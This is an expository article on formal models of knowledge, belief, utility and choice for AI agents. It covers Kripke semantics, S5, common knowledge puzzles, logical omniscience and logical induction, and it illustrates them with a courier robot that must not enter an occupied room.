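# Formal models of knowledge, belief and decision-making for AI agents that act on stated goals

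## The parts of a formal agent model

A formal agent model is a mathematical description of an agent, which is anything that receives information and selects actions, such as a program, a robot, a person, or a language model with tools. The model describes which possibilities the agent can tell apart, how likely it considers each one, what goal it acts on, and what rule it uses to choose an action. Logicians, economists and computer scientists developed these parts separately, mostly between the 1940s and the 1980s. Engineers now use them to reason about machines that take an instruction and carry it out on their own.

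For example, the owner of an office courier robot tells it to deliver a parcel to room 4 and never to enter a room in use. The robot stops in the corridor. The door of room 3 is open, and the camera shows that the room is empty. The door of room 4 is shut, the microphone picks up nothing, and the robot has no sensor that reaches past the door. Its booking records show that people are in room 4 at this hour on one afternoon in five. The robot can go in now, or it can wait until six o'clock, when everyone has gone home, and deliver the parcel late.

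The robot's information is whatever its sensors and memory give it at that moment. Its belief is the one-in-five figure, its goal is the instruction, and its choice rule turns the other three parts into an action. Keeping these parts separate helps identify the cause when something goes wrong. Suppose the robot opens the door on a meeting. The microphone may have failed, or the records may have been a year old and a sales team had since moved in. Whoever typed the instruction may have left off the second half, or the programmer may have written a rule that compares actions only by their best possible outcomes. People in the meeting would see the same mistake in every case, but each cause needs a different repair. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a delivery drone with a perfectly friendly goal sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway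 as the destination.

### Information and belief

A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the model describes them. If the model covers only whether room 3 is in use and whether room 4 is in use, there are four possible worlds. A proposition is a statement that is true or false in each world. For example, "room 4 is in use" is true in two of the four. The camera picture rules out the two worlds with somebody in room 3. The remaining two differ only in whether room 4 is in use, and the robot has no information that distinguishes them. If knowledge means truth in every possible world the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, the robot knows that room 3 is free but does not know whether room 4 is.

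Whoever builds the model has to choose the list of propositions first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) builds a four-world model with the same structure, using a hen and a dog in a yard, and warns that standard logics of knowledge assume the list is complete. If the building manager renumbered the rooms last night and the model has no proposition about room numbers, none of its worlds can represent the resulting mistake.

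Most agents act more than once, so most models cover a period of time. A state is the condition of the environment at one moment. For example, the state at five past two might be that there are people in room 4 and the robot is outside it with the parcel. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) calls a whole course of events a run, and its possible worlds are pairs of a run and a time.

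The agent has only a local state, made up of its observations and memory at that moment, and cannot see the state itself. The modeller decides what to include in the local state. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the rule of thumb that it should include whatever local information the agent may use when it decides. For the courier, that means the camera picture, the silence on the microphone, the map, the records and the instruction.

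A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every local state. A quiet meeting and an empty room produce the same local state in the courier, so no policy can have it wait in one case and enter in the other. If the policy randomizes, it must use the same probabilities in both cases. Halpern and Moses begin by observing that people state the task of a computer network in terms of the whole network, while each processor can act only on its local information. Similarly, the owner's instruction is about who is in room 4, but the courier has to act on a picture of a door.

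The vocabulary varies between fields. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* uses "protocol" for what this account calls a "policy", and Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory* matches the local state to what game theorists call a player's type or information set.

Possibility has no degrees, so a room that people use one afternoon in five and a room that they use one in five hundred both count as possibly in use. A sensible courier would still treat them differently. Probability as degree of belief captures the difference with a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the agent considers a proposition to be. The courier assigns 0.2 to "room 4 is in use". The agent's belief state is a probability distribution over all the states the environment might be in. Unlike knowledge in the technical sense, beliefs can be mistaken, as the year-old booking records show. Halpern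 and Moses identify this difference as the main one philosophers use to distinguish knowledge from belief.

### Goal and choice rule

The instruction in English leaves a good deal open. How much worse is a late delivery than a prompt one? How bad is an intrusion? Utility answers with a number for each outcome, chosen so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Suppose the owner settles on 10 for a prompt delivery to an empty room, 6 for a delivery after six o'clock, and −50 for walking in on people. The expected value of an option is the average of its numbers, each weighted by its probability. For going in now that is

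0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2.

Waiting gives 6 for certain. If the robot's choice rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, it waits.

The −50 has meaning only in relation to the other utilities, so doubling every number or adding 100 to each leaves all the comparisons unchanged. If *p* is the probability that room 4 is in use, going in beats waiting when 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* is more than 6, which happens when *p* is below 1/15. By choosing these utilities, the owner has accepted any risk of intrusion below one in fifteen in exchange for a prompt delivery.

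That is not what "never" means. If the owner raises the penalty from 50 to a larger number *L*, the threshold falls to 4/(10 + *L*), but no finite *L* brings it to zero. An owner who means "never" literally needs either a different kind of goal, such as a formula that must hold at every moment, or a choice rule that removes forbidden actions before comparing the rest.

### Where the parts came from

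Rules for reasoning about what people know date back at least to 1387, when the English philosopher Ralph Strode published a system of them. The modern subject began with a 1951 work by the logician G. H. von Wright and took its lasting form in Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds, so that a person knows something if it is true in every world compatible with what that person knows.

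In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, published a theory of rational choice among gambles. As Levine states their theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in the gambles as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage instead derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences among acts. Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the rational agent of economics textbooks to this book. That agent maximises expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence.

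When a model has several agents, what each knows about the others also matters. The extreme case is common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis in 1969. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) then put the idea into mathematical form. It represents each person's information as a division of the possible worlds into groups, where the person cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. It proves that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Aumann noted that the result is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

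Halpern and Moses applied the framework to computers in a 1984 conference paper and its 1990 journal version. Their agents are processors that exchange messages, and a processor knows a fact if that fact holds at every point where the processor would have the same view. The paper won the Gödel Prize in 1997 and the Dijkstra Prize in 2009, according to the obituary *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026).

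Intention came last. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people settle on a plan that then limits what they consider, rather than weighing everything afresh at each moment. In a formal model, an intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to and keeps until a stated condition is met. A courier that has decided to wait until six does not redo the calculation each time it hears a footstep in the corridor, though it should probably do so if the door of room 4 opens.

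### Specifying, proving, describing

What would make a model wrong depends on what somebody is using it for.

An engineer can use a formal agent model to specify a machine, which is then correct if it behaves as the model describes. Such a specification cannot be false, but it can describe behavior the engineer doesn't want. Levine gives the example of a tool for proving inequalities that returns a flawless proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind. Similarly, a courier that drops the parcel into the waste-paper bin in room 4 when the room is empty has done everything it was instructed to do.

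A model can also be used to prove something about a machine. Suppose a panel beside each door is green only when the room is empty and will stay empty for the next thirty seconds. Suppose also that the courier robot enters only if the panel is green when it decides, and that it needs ten seconds to get through the door. Then the robot never enters a room in use, because the room is empty when it decides and still empty ten seconds later. The proof covers every run of the system, including those nobody has tested. But it depends on the panel's guarantee, and would fail if that guarantee covered only five seconds.

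Proofs of this kind rely heavily on the word "knows", which can sound odd when the agent is a small program. Moses asks what it could mean for ten lines of code, with no soul, to know anything. He replies that a designer can ascribe knowledge to the program based on the information it has, without claiming that it has feelings or self-awareness. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this notion of knowledge external, meaning that the designer uses it to analyze the program, but the program cannot answer questions based on it. They contrast it with the classical AI practice of crediting a machine with knowing the facts stored in its data structures.

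A neural network is harder to describe with a formal model because its developers do not write down its beliefs or goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they adjust the strengths of the network's internal connections until its outputs improve, so that it learns its tasks from data instead of hand-written instructions. A formal model of such a network is a hypothesis inferred from what the network does, and it can be false.

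Inferring an agent's beliefs and utilities from its behaviour is difficult because different combinations can lead to the same action. Suppose an observer sees a trained courier waiting outside room 4. The utilities above explain this, with a probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 50. A probability of 0.02 and a penalty of 500 also explain it, because going in is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 500 = −0.2, which is still less than 6. But if new evidence changes the probability to 0.05, a courier with the smaller penalty goes in (7 against 6), while one with the larger penalty keeps waiting. Levine reports more generally that, without further assumptions, no amount of behaviour is enough to recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs about the world.

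A second doubt is whether the recovered numbers would represent real beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises this doubt about people. Someone's preferences might satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still be quite disconnected from what that person believes and wants, in which case the derived probabilities and utilities would describe only the person's choices. The entry leans towards taking the numbers as real beliefs and desires, because this best explains the choices. For machines, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a more modest position. It treats a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. Levine thinks this is increasingly useful for AI agents and a mistake for calculators. But successful prediction under familiar conditions is weak evidence that prediction will succeed under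 unfamiliar ones, as the two couriers show.

### Language-model agents

The difficulty matters because most AI agents in use in 2026 have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what is likely to follow a given fragment. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The model itself only produces text, so engineers make an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program, called the harness, that turns some of that text into actions.

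Suppose the owner replaces the courier's software with such a system. The harness gives the model the owner's instruction and a list of tools: look up the bookings, take a picture, drive, wait. The model generates text that calls the bookings lookup. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model then continues generating, perhaps calling for a picture next, until it produces a command to drive or wait. *Memorix* (2026) describes this loop as the basic turn of an agent. According to *Phronix* (2026), the model keeps nothing between calls except what the harness includes in its input again.

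Two parts of a formal model, the local state and the policy, are easy to identify here. The local state at each step is the text the language model receives as input, which excludes any file the agent has not opened. For example, *Memorix* describes a rules file in a subfolder that takes effect only when the agent accesses files in that folder. If the owner's note about knocking first is in a folder the courier never opens, the note does not affect what the courier does. The policy is the probability the language model assigns to each possible continuation, and therefore to each possible command.

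Belief and utility are harder to identify, because no line of code or table stores the probability 0.2 or the utilities 10, 6 and −50. Users often state the goal in plain language, and the owner can read it in the courier's prompt, but that sentence is an input, like the camera picture, and how it affects the system's behaviour depends on training. Asking the system doesn't settle the question either. It may well write that room 4 has a 20 per cent chance of being in use, but that statement is another output and may not match what the system does at the door. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether anything in the system functions as a belief or a preference.

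## Knowledge as truth in every situation the agent cannot rule out

The courier robot knows that room 3 is free because the room is free in both of the worlds that fit its camera picture. Longer statements, such as "the robot knows that it does not know whether room 4 is in use", need a more careful definition. Logicians use a structure named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. A Kripke model consists of:

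- a non-empty set W of possible worlds;
- for each agent i, an accessibility relation Rᵢ, which links a world w to every world that i cannot rule out when w is the actual one;
- a valuation V, which gives, for each basic proposition, the set of worlds where it is true.

"Not" and "and" work in each world as they do in ordinary logic. The one new clause is for Kᵢφ, read "agent i knows that φ":

Kᵢφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v to which Rᵢ links w.

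The courier's model has four worlds, and its relation links two worlds whenever they agree about room 3. Suppose both rooms are free. The robot cannot rule out the world where only room 4 is in use, so it does not know whether room 4 is free. This is true in both worlds the robot considers possible, so by the same clause it knows that it does not know. A designer could program the robot to respond to that condition by ringing reception, for example.

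With several agents, a model may need two worlds with identical basic facts. For example, couriers a and b may both know that room 4 is free, while b does not know that a knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a three-world model with this structure. Room 4 is free in w₁ and w₂ and in use in w₃. Courier b cannot tell w₁ from w₂, and courier a cannot tell w₂ from w₃. At w₁ both know that the room is free, but b cannot rule out w₂, where a does not know it.

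### The axioms of S5

If the accessibility relation links two worlds when the agent cannot tell them apart, it must be an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into separate groups and links each world to every world in its group. The logic of such models is S5, and each of its axioms corresponds to a property of the relation.

| Axiom | In words | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|
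| K: Kᵢφ ∧ Kᵢ(φ → ψ) → Kᵢψ | If i knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then i knows ψ | None: it holds in every Kripke model |
| T: Kᵢφ → φ | Whatever i knows is true | Reflexive: every world has a link to itself |
| 4: Kᵢφ → KᵢKᵢφ | If i knows φ, i knows that it knows φ | Transitive: if w has a link to v and v to u, then w has a link to u |
| 5: ¬Kᵢφ → Kᵢ¬Kᵢφ | If i does not know φ, i knows that it does not know φ | Euclidean: if w has links to v and to u, then v has a link to u |

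S5 also has a rule, necessitation, by which an agent knows every valid formula, meaning every formula that is true at all worlds of all the models in question. Axiom 4 follows from the other three axioms, but logicians often list it because people argue about it separately.

Each axiom and its matching property imply each other, which is easiest to see for T. If every world has a link to itself, then whatever is true at all the worlds linked from w is also true at w, so T holds. If some world w has no link to itself, p can be false at w and true everywhere else. The agent then "knows" p at w although p is false there, so T fails.

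Philosophers broadly accept T. Hintikka rejected 5. He argued that the relation is not symmetric, because a state in which the agent has learned more is possible from its present state, but its present state is no longer possible once it has learned more. Timothy Williamson rejects 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. For belief, modellers usually drop T and require only that the agent never believes a contradiction.

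If an agent has S5 knowledge and that kind of belief, and believes whatever it knows, it can never wrongly believe that it knows something. The encyclopedia credits this result to Frans Voorbraak. Suppose the courier believes it knows that room 4 is free, but does not know it. By axiom 5, it knows that it doesn't know, so it also believes that it doesn't know. Its beliefs are then inconsistent, which the logic rules out. A courier with year-old booking records could easily make this mistake, and anyone who wants to model it has to give up axiom 5, the assumption that agents believe whatever they know, or the assumption that their beliefs are consistent.

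### Reading the relation off a system

In a philosophical example, the author stipulates which worlds an agent can tell apart. For a machine, Halpern and Moses derive this from a description of the system. The worlds are the system's points, each of which is a pair of a run and a time. The modeller assigns each agent a view at every point, which can depend only on what the agent started with and has observed since. The relation links two points when the agent has the same view at both. This is an equivalence relation, so all of S5 holds without further assumptions.

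The modeller still has two choices, and the first is which runs to include. A courier robot that sees the green panel beside the door knows that the room is empty if the panel is right in every run. If the modeller adds one run in which the panel sticks on green during a meeting, the robot no longer knows this at any point where its local state matches its local state in the faulty run, although nothing inside the robot has changed. Knowledge in this sense depends on which failures the modeller assumes can happen, and a single failure is enough to remove it, however improbable.

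The second choice is the view. If the view is the agent's complete history, the agent never forgets, so it still knows that it once knew a fact after that fact stops being true. If the view is only the current local state, two different histories can lead to the same state, and the agent then cannot tell which occurred. Halpern and Moses consider the extreme case of a view that is identical at every point. An agent with this view still knows every fact that holds at all points of the system.

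### What a group knows

The same relations define several kinds of group knowledge.

- Everyone in group G knows φ, written Eφ, if Kᵢφ holds for each member i.
- G has distributed knowledge of φ, written Dφ, if φ holds at every world that no member can rule out. One courier may know that the sales team is in today, and another that the sales team always uses room 4 when it is in. Neither knows that room 4 is in use, but an agent with both their views would.
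- φ is common knowledge in G, written Cφ, if Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on all hold.

In the model, Eφ is true at a world when φ is true at every world one link away, where the link may belong to any member of G. EEφ is true when φ is true at every world two links away. Common knowledge of φ therefore requires φ to be true at every world reachable by any finite chain of these links.

There is also a definition that avoids the infinite list. Common knowledge satisfies the equation

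Cφ ↔ E(φ ∧ Cφ),

so φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that φ is true and that it is common knowledge. This is a fixed-point equation, because Cφ appears on both sides. It has more than one solution. A contradiction in place of Cφ also satisfies it, since nobody can know a contradiction. Cφ is the greatest solution, the one true at the most worlds.

Halpern and Moses pair the equation with an induction rule. If everyone knows φ whenever φ holds, then φ is common knowledge whenever it holds. Processors that act on the contents of one shared memory meet this condition for everything any of them knows, so distributed knowledge, "everyone knows" and common knowledge coincide for them. Common knowledge is harder to attain for processors with separate memories, which matters because some joint actions require it.

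### The muddy children

The standard illustration is the muddy children puzzle. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) traces it to a parlour game with burnt cork, described in an 1823 footnote to Rabelais. Of three children, Ann and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Cath does not. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. The children are truthful and perfect reasoners, they respond simultaneously, and all of this is common knowledge.

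Van Ditmarsch (2025) draws the worlds as the corners of a cube and names each by three digits, one per child, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The actual world is 110. Each child's relation links each pair of worlds that differ only in that child's digit. A public event deletes the worlds where it could not have happened.

| Event | Worlds that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The children look at one another | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 8 |
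| The father makes his announcement | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 7 |
| First request: nobody steps forward | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 4 |
| Second request: Ann and Bob step forward | 110 | 1 |

In world 100, Ann would have seen two clean faces, known after the announcement that she was muddy, and stepped forward at the first request. Nobody did, which rules out 100. The same reasoning rules out 010 and 001. Ann had been unsure only whether the world was 110 or 010, so she now knows that she is muddy, and Bob can reason likewise. Cath sees two muddy faces and cannot yet tell whether the world is 110 or 111. In 111 all three children would still have been unsure and nobody would have stepped forward, so when Ann and Bob do, Cath learns that she is clean.

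The children already knew what the father told them, because each could see at least one muddy face, but not all of them knew that the others knew it. Before he spoke, Ann could not rule out 010, where Bob sees two clean faces, and in 010 Bob could not rule out 000, where nobody is muddy. So Ann did not know that Bob knew somebody was muddy. The announcement deletes 000, which leaves no chain of links to a world without mud, and it becomes common knowledge that somebody is muddy.

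Without the father's announcement, no child would ever have stepped forward. In the full cube, every world has a partner for each child, so no child knows its own state in any of the eight worlds. "Nobody steps forward" is then true in every world and deletes none of them, however often the father asks. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child privately would not have helped either. Deleting worlds for everybody represents only public events, and a whisper that the others do not notice needs a different operation.

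A more informative announcement can even leave Ann worse off. Van Ditmarsch points out that if the first announcement removes a whole edge of the cube, such as 000 and 100, Ann never finds out whether she is muddy. "Bob or Cath is muddy" removes both of these worlds, while "at least one of you is muddy" removes only 000. Bob sees that Cath is clean and steps forward at once. But he would have done the same in 010, so Ann learns nothing about herself from this or any later round.

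### Logical omniscience

The puzzle stipulates that the children are perfect reasoners, but the definition of knowledge already implies this. Suppose an agent knows φ at w and also knows that φ implies ψ. Then φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true at every world linked from w. Each world obeys ordinary logic, so ψ is also true at all of them, which means the agent knows ψ. The agent also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold at every world. It therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

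The derivation uses no property of the accessibility relation, so it still holds if we weaken S5 by dropping T, 4 or 5. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) draws the same conclusion and points to other kinds of logic for agents with limited resources. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that knowledge in these systems is closed under principles besides implication, such as logical equivalence and conjunction, and that any remedy must specify how much reasoning ability the agent has.

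No real reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In a Kripke model, anyone who knew those axioms would already have known the hypothesis.

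More computing power would not close the gap entirely. Suppose an agent knows basic arithmetic, expressed in a language that can describe computer programs. If a program eventually halts, arithmetic implies that it halts, because one can write out its run step by step, so the agent knows that it halts. If the program never halts, the agent does not know that it halts, because only truths can be known. A machine that could always report correctly whether it had this knowledge would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can.

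How much harm this does depends on how the model is used. It is harmless in impossibility proofs, because if an agent could not complete a task even knowing every consequence of its complete history, then no real agent with that history can complete it. It is a serious problem for someone who writes the rule "if you know φ, do this" and expects a machine to follow it. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of an attacker who has intercepted a very large number. Its factors follow from the number, so the attacker "knows" them, yet the system's security depends on the attacker being unable to compute them.

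Hintikka recognized the difficulty in 1962, accepting that a person may know p without seeing that it entails q. One way to keep his definition is to read K as implicit knowledge, meaning whatever follows from the agent's information, and to add a second notion for the knowledge the agent can use.

### Restricting what the agent explicitly knows

Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, gives each agent a set of formulas that it is aware of at each world. The agent explicitly knows φ if φ is in that set and is true at every world the agent cannot rule out. The logic still uses possible worlds, and if the accessibility relation is reflexive, whatever the agent explicitly knows is true. It also gives the sensible result that a courier whose software has no notion of a fire drill has no explicit knowledge about fire drills.

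The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) singles out a formula that remains valid in awareness logic: if an agent implicitly knows φ and implicitly knows that φ implies ψ, then it explicitly knows ψ as long as it is aware of ψ. Mathematicians had been aware of the hypothesis for 167 years. To represent them as not knowing it, the modeller must leave it out of their awareness sets, and "aware" then has to mean something like "has worked out". The logic does not explain how an agent works something out.

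A belief base is the set of formulas an agent has stored. In the version by Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025), an agent explicitly believes the formulas in its base and implicitly believes whatever follows from them. The accessibility relation is derived from the base, so a state is possible for the agent if it satisfies every formula in the base. Suppose the courier has stored "the sales team is in" and "if the sales team is in, room 4 is in use". It believes implicitly, but not explicitly, that room 4 is in use. This is close to how a programmer would represent an agent's beliefs. A group's distributed belief comes from merging the members' bases.

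The drawback is that explicit belief now obeys almost no logical laws. For example, a base can contain "p and q" without containing p. Implicit belief is still logically omniscient, and if two stored reports contradict each other, no state satisfies the base and the agent implicitly believes everything. Lorini and Rozplokhas deal with conflicts by giving stored formulas weights. The strength of an implicit belief is then the amount of information that could be removed from the base, no matter which items were removed, without losing the conclusion. If the microphone and the booking records each contribute "room 4 is free", the agent would still believe it if either report were removed.

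In models of algorithmic knowledge, the agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each formula, and it knows φ if the answer to φ is "Yes". If the algorithm is sound, a "Yes" guarantees that φ is true at all the worlds the agent considers possible. This approach handles the factoring case directly, because the modeller can limit the attacker to algorithms that run in a reasonable time, such as one that tries every divisor up to a million and then answers "?". But the general theory adds very little, because somebody has to analyze the particular algorithm to find out what the agent knows.

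Halpern and Pucella make this loss precise. They compare awareness, algorithmic knowledge, a plain list of known formulas, and models with "impossible worlds" where the laws of logic may fail. In their most general forms, all four are equally expressive. For any finite set of formulas, even {p, not p}, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly that set. So no axiom about knowledge is valid in any of them, and one cannot infer anything an agent knows from anything else it knows.

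Awareness logic is equivalent to a plain list of what the agent knows only if the agent may consider no ordinary world possible. If it must consider at least one possible, it cannot know both p and not p, because everything it knows must be true together in that world, whereas a plain list can still contain both. The difference matters when the modeller adds probabilities, because there must be worlds to assign them to.

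An engineer can also accept omniscience over a small language, along with the computation it requires. In S5 with finitely many basic propositions, checking whether a formula is valid is always possible but computationally hard, and it is harder still with several agents. Liu and Belle (2026), in *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, consider a single robot and specify that a given knowledge base is *all* it knows. If the robot knows only that it is holding object A or object B, it follows that it also knows it doesn't know which. Their method compiles the knowledge base once into a circuit, which may take exponential time, and then answers each query in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. A courier with a fixed building map could use this method, but a mathematician could not, because the method covers only finitely many propositions.

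### Degrees of belief in unproved statements

Using probabilities does not avoid the problem. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. So if φ is true, an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ, even if it has not calculated any digits. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example and distinguishes uncertainty about the digit from uncertainty about a coin toss. An agent has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but it could work out the digit by thinking for longer.

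The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact the agent doesn't can also construct such a set, so avoiding every Dutch book requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the agent withstand bookmakers with limited computing power.

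Their construction works like a stock market. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for φ on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for responding to each day's prices. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, so on any day they have one possible value for each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences proved so far, considering only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these possible values rise without limit over time while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor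 exists for any such theorem prover.

Paying out on truth assignments, and not only on proofs, matters when the prover can neither prove nor refute a sentence φ. If shares paid only on proof, shares in φ and "not φ" would both be worthless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the rule about consistent assignments lets unprovable sentences keep a positive price and makes the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.

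Many good properties follow from this criterion. Prices converge, because if the price of φ kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, prices satisfy the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems with very long proofs, the inductor's day-n price for the nth theorem must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. If it stayed well below $1, a trader could keep buying and wait for the proofs. If no fast method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

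*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains how this fits with Turing's theorem. Given an easily listed sequence of programs that all halt, the inductor learns to assign high probability to their halting. If the programs in such a sequence never halt, it learns to assign low probability to their halting within any computable time limit, but this does not settle whether they halt at all. The inductor also satisfies an approximate version of axioms 4 and 5, since it learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current prices.

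Logical induction guarantees nothing about the probability of a particular sentence on a particular day. Its results hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so a logical inductor could assign the Riemann hypothesis almost any probability until its prover reaches a proof. The algorithm also uses resources inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions to spend time on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

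## What an agent must know before it can act

If its owner tells the courier robot never to enter a room in use, the robot must know that a room is free before entering it, even though the instruction does not mention knowledge. Suppose the robot enters room 4 when it cannot rule out a meeting there. It would be in the same local state if a quiet meeting were under way, so it would enter then too and break the instruction.

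Moses generalizes this argument into the knowledge of preconditions principle: if p is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then so is the agent's knowing p. A condition is necessary if it is true at every point of every run at which the agent performs the action.

To prove this, suppose the agent performs the action at some point without knowing p. By the definition of knowledge, the agent has the same local state at another point where p is false. Its local state determines whether it performs the action, so it performs the action there too. This contradicts the assumption that p is a necessary condition for the action.

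The proof assumes that the local state determines whether the agent acts. This is true if the agent follows a deterministic protocol (a policy for each agent) and can move at every time step. An agent that tosses a coin might act at only one of the two points. The same can happen in an asynchronous system, where the environment determines when each agent gets a turn. Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover both cases.

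The principle can have unwelcome results. If a bank's cash machines may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts, a machine that has lost its connection to the bank must turn away even a rich customer. Similarly, a literal "never" keeps the courier outside room 4 as long as it cannot rule out a meeting. The owner can install a reliable panel beside the door, accept a small risk, or put up with a robot that always waits.

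It can be hard to see what an agent needs in order to know something. In another of Moses's examples, four computers stand in a line, each with a number, and the first must print the largest number and nothing else. A single message is enough if each computer passes along the larger of its own number and the one it has received. But if the first computer cannot rule out a fifth computer, even receiving all four numbers is not enough. An agent can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose all the computers start together, each message takes one time step, and each computer forwards only numbers larger than any it has already sent. If the first computer knows that no other is more than three steps away, it knows the maximum after three steps, even if the last message it received arrived after one.

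### Acting in order and acting together

Rules that fix the order in which several agents act require them to know things about each other. Suppose one courier may unlock a laboratory only after the fumes have cleared, a second may carry a crate in only after the first has unlocked the door, and a third may lock up only after the second has delivered the crate. The first must know that the fumes have cleared. The second must know that the first has unlocked the door, and therefore that the first knows the fumes have cleared. The third must know that the second knows that the first knows the fumes have cleared. Moses proves that a fixed order of actions requires such nested knowledge, provided that the original fact, once true, stays true and that each agent remembers its own action.

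If message delays have no upper bound, this requires a chain of messages from the first courier through the second to the third, by an older theorem of Chandy and Misra. A message from the first courier to both of the others is not enough. Agents with clocks and known limits on delays have more options, because they can also learn from the passage of time.

Simultaneous action requires common knowledge. Suppose couriers a and b must lift a table at the same moment, and may do so only if nothing is on it. Then a must know that the table is clear before lifting. Since b never lifts without a, b's lifting also requires that a know this, so b must know that a knows it. By the same reasoning, a must know that b knows that a knows it, and so on through every level.

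Moses applies this result to the firing squad problem, in which a group must act simultaneously after any member receives a "go" signal. The members cannot act until it is common knowledge that the signal has arrived. If they act as soon as this is common knowledge, they act together, because it becomes common knowledge to all of them at the same instant.

### The two generals

In 1978, the database researcher Jim Gray described a case where this requirement is impossible to meet. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have not agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture.

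General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A cannot yet attack. B sends a confirmation, which also arrives, but B does not know that A has it. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. They assume that the protocol is deterministic, that neither general attacks if no message arrives, and that neither ever attacks alone. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack.

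- With no messages, there is no attack, by assumption.
- Suppose there can be no attack after k or fewer messages, but the generals do attack in some run after k + 1. Compare this with a run that is the same until the last of these messages is about to arrive, after which that messenger and all later ones get lost. The sender of that message has the same local state in both runs, because it receives nothing more in either, so it attacks in both. The other general must then attack too. But this is an attack after at most k messages, which contradicts the supposition.

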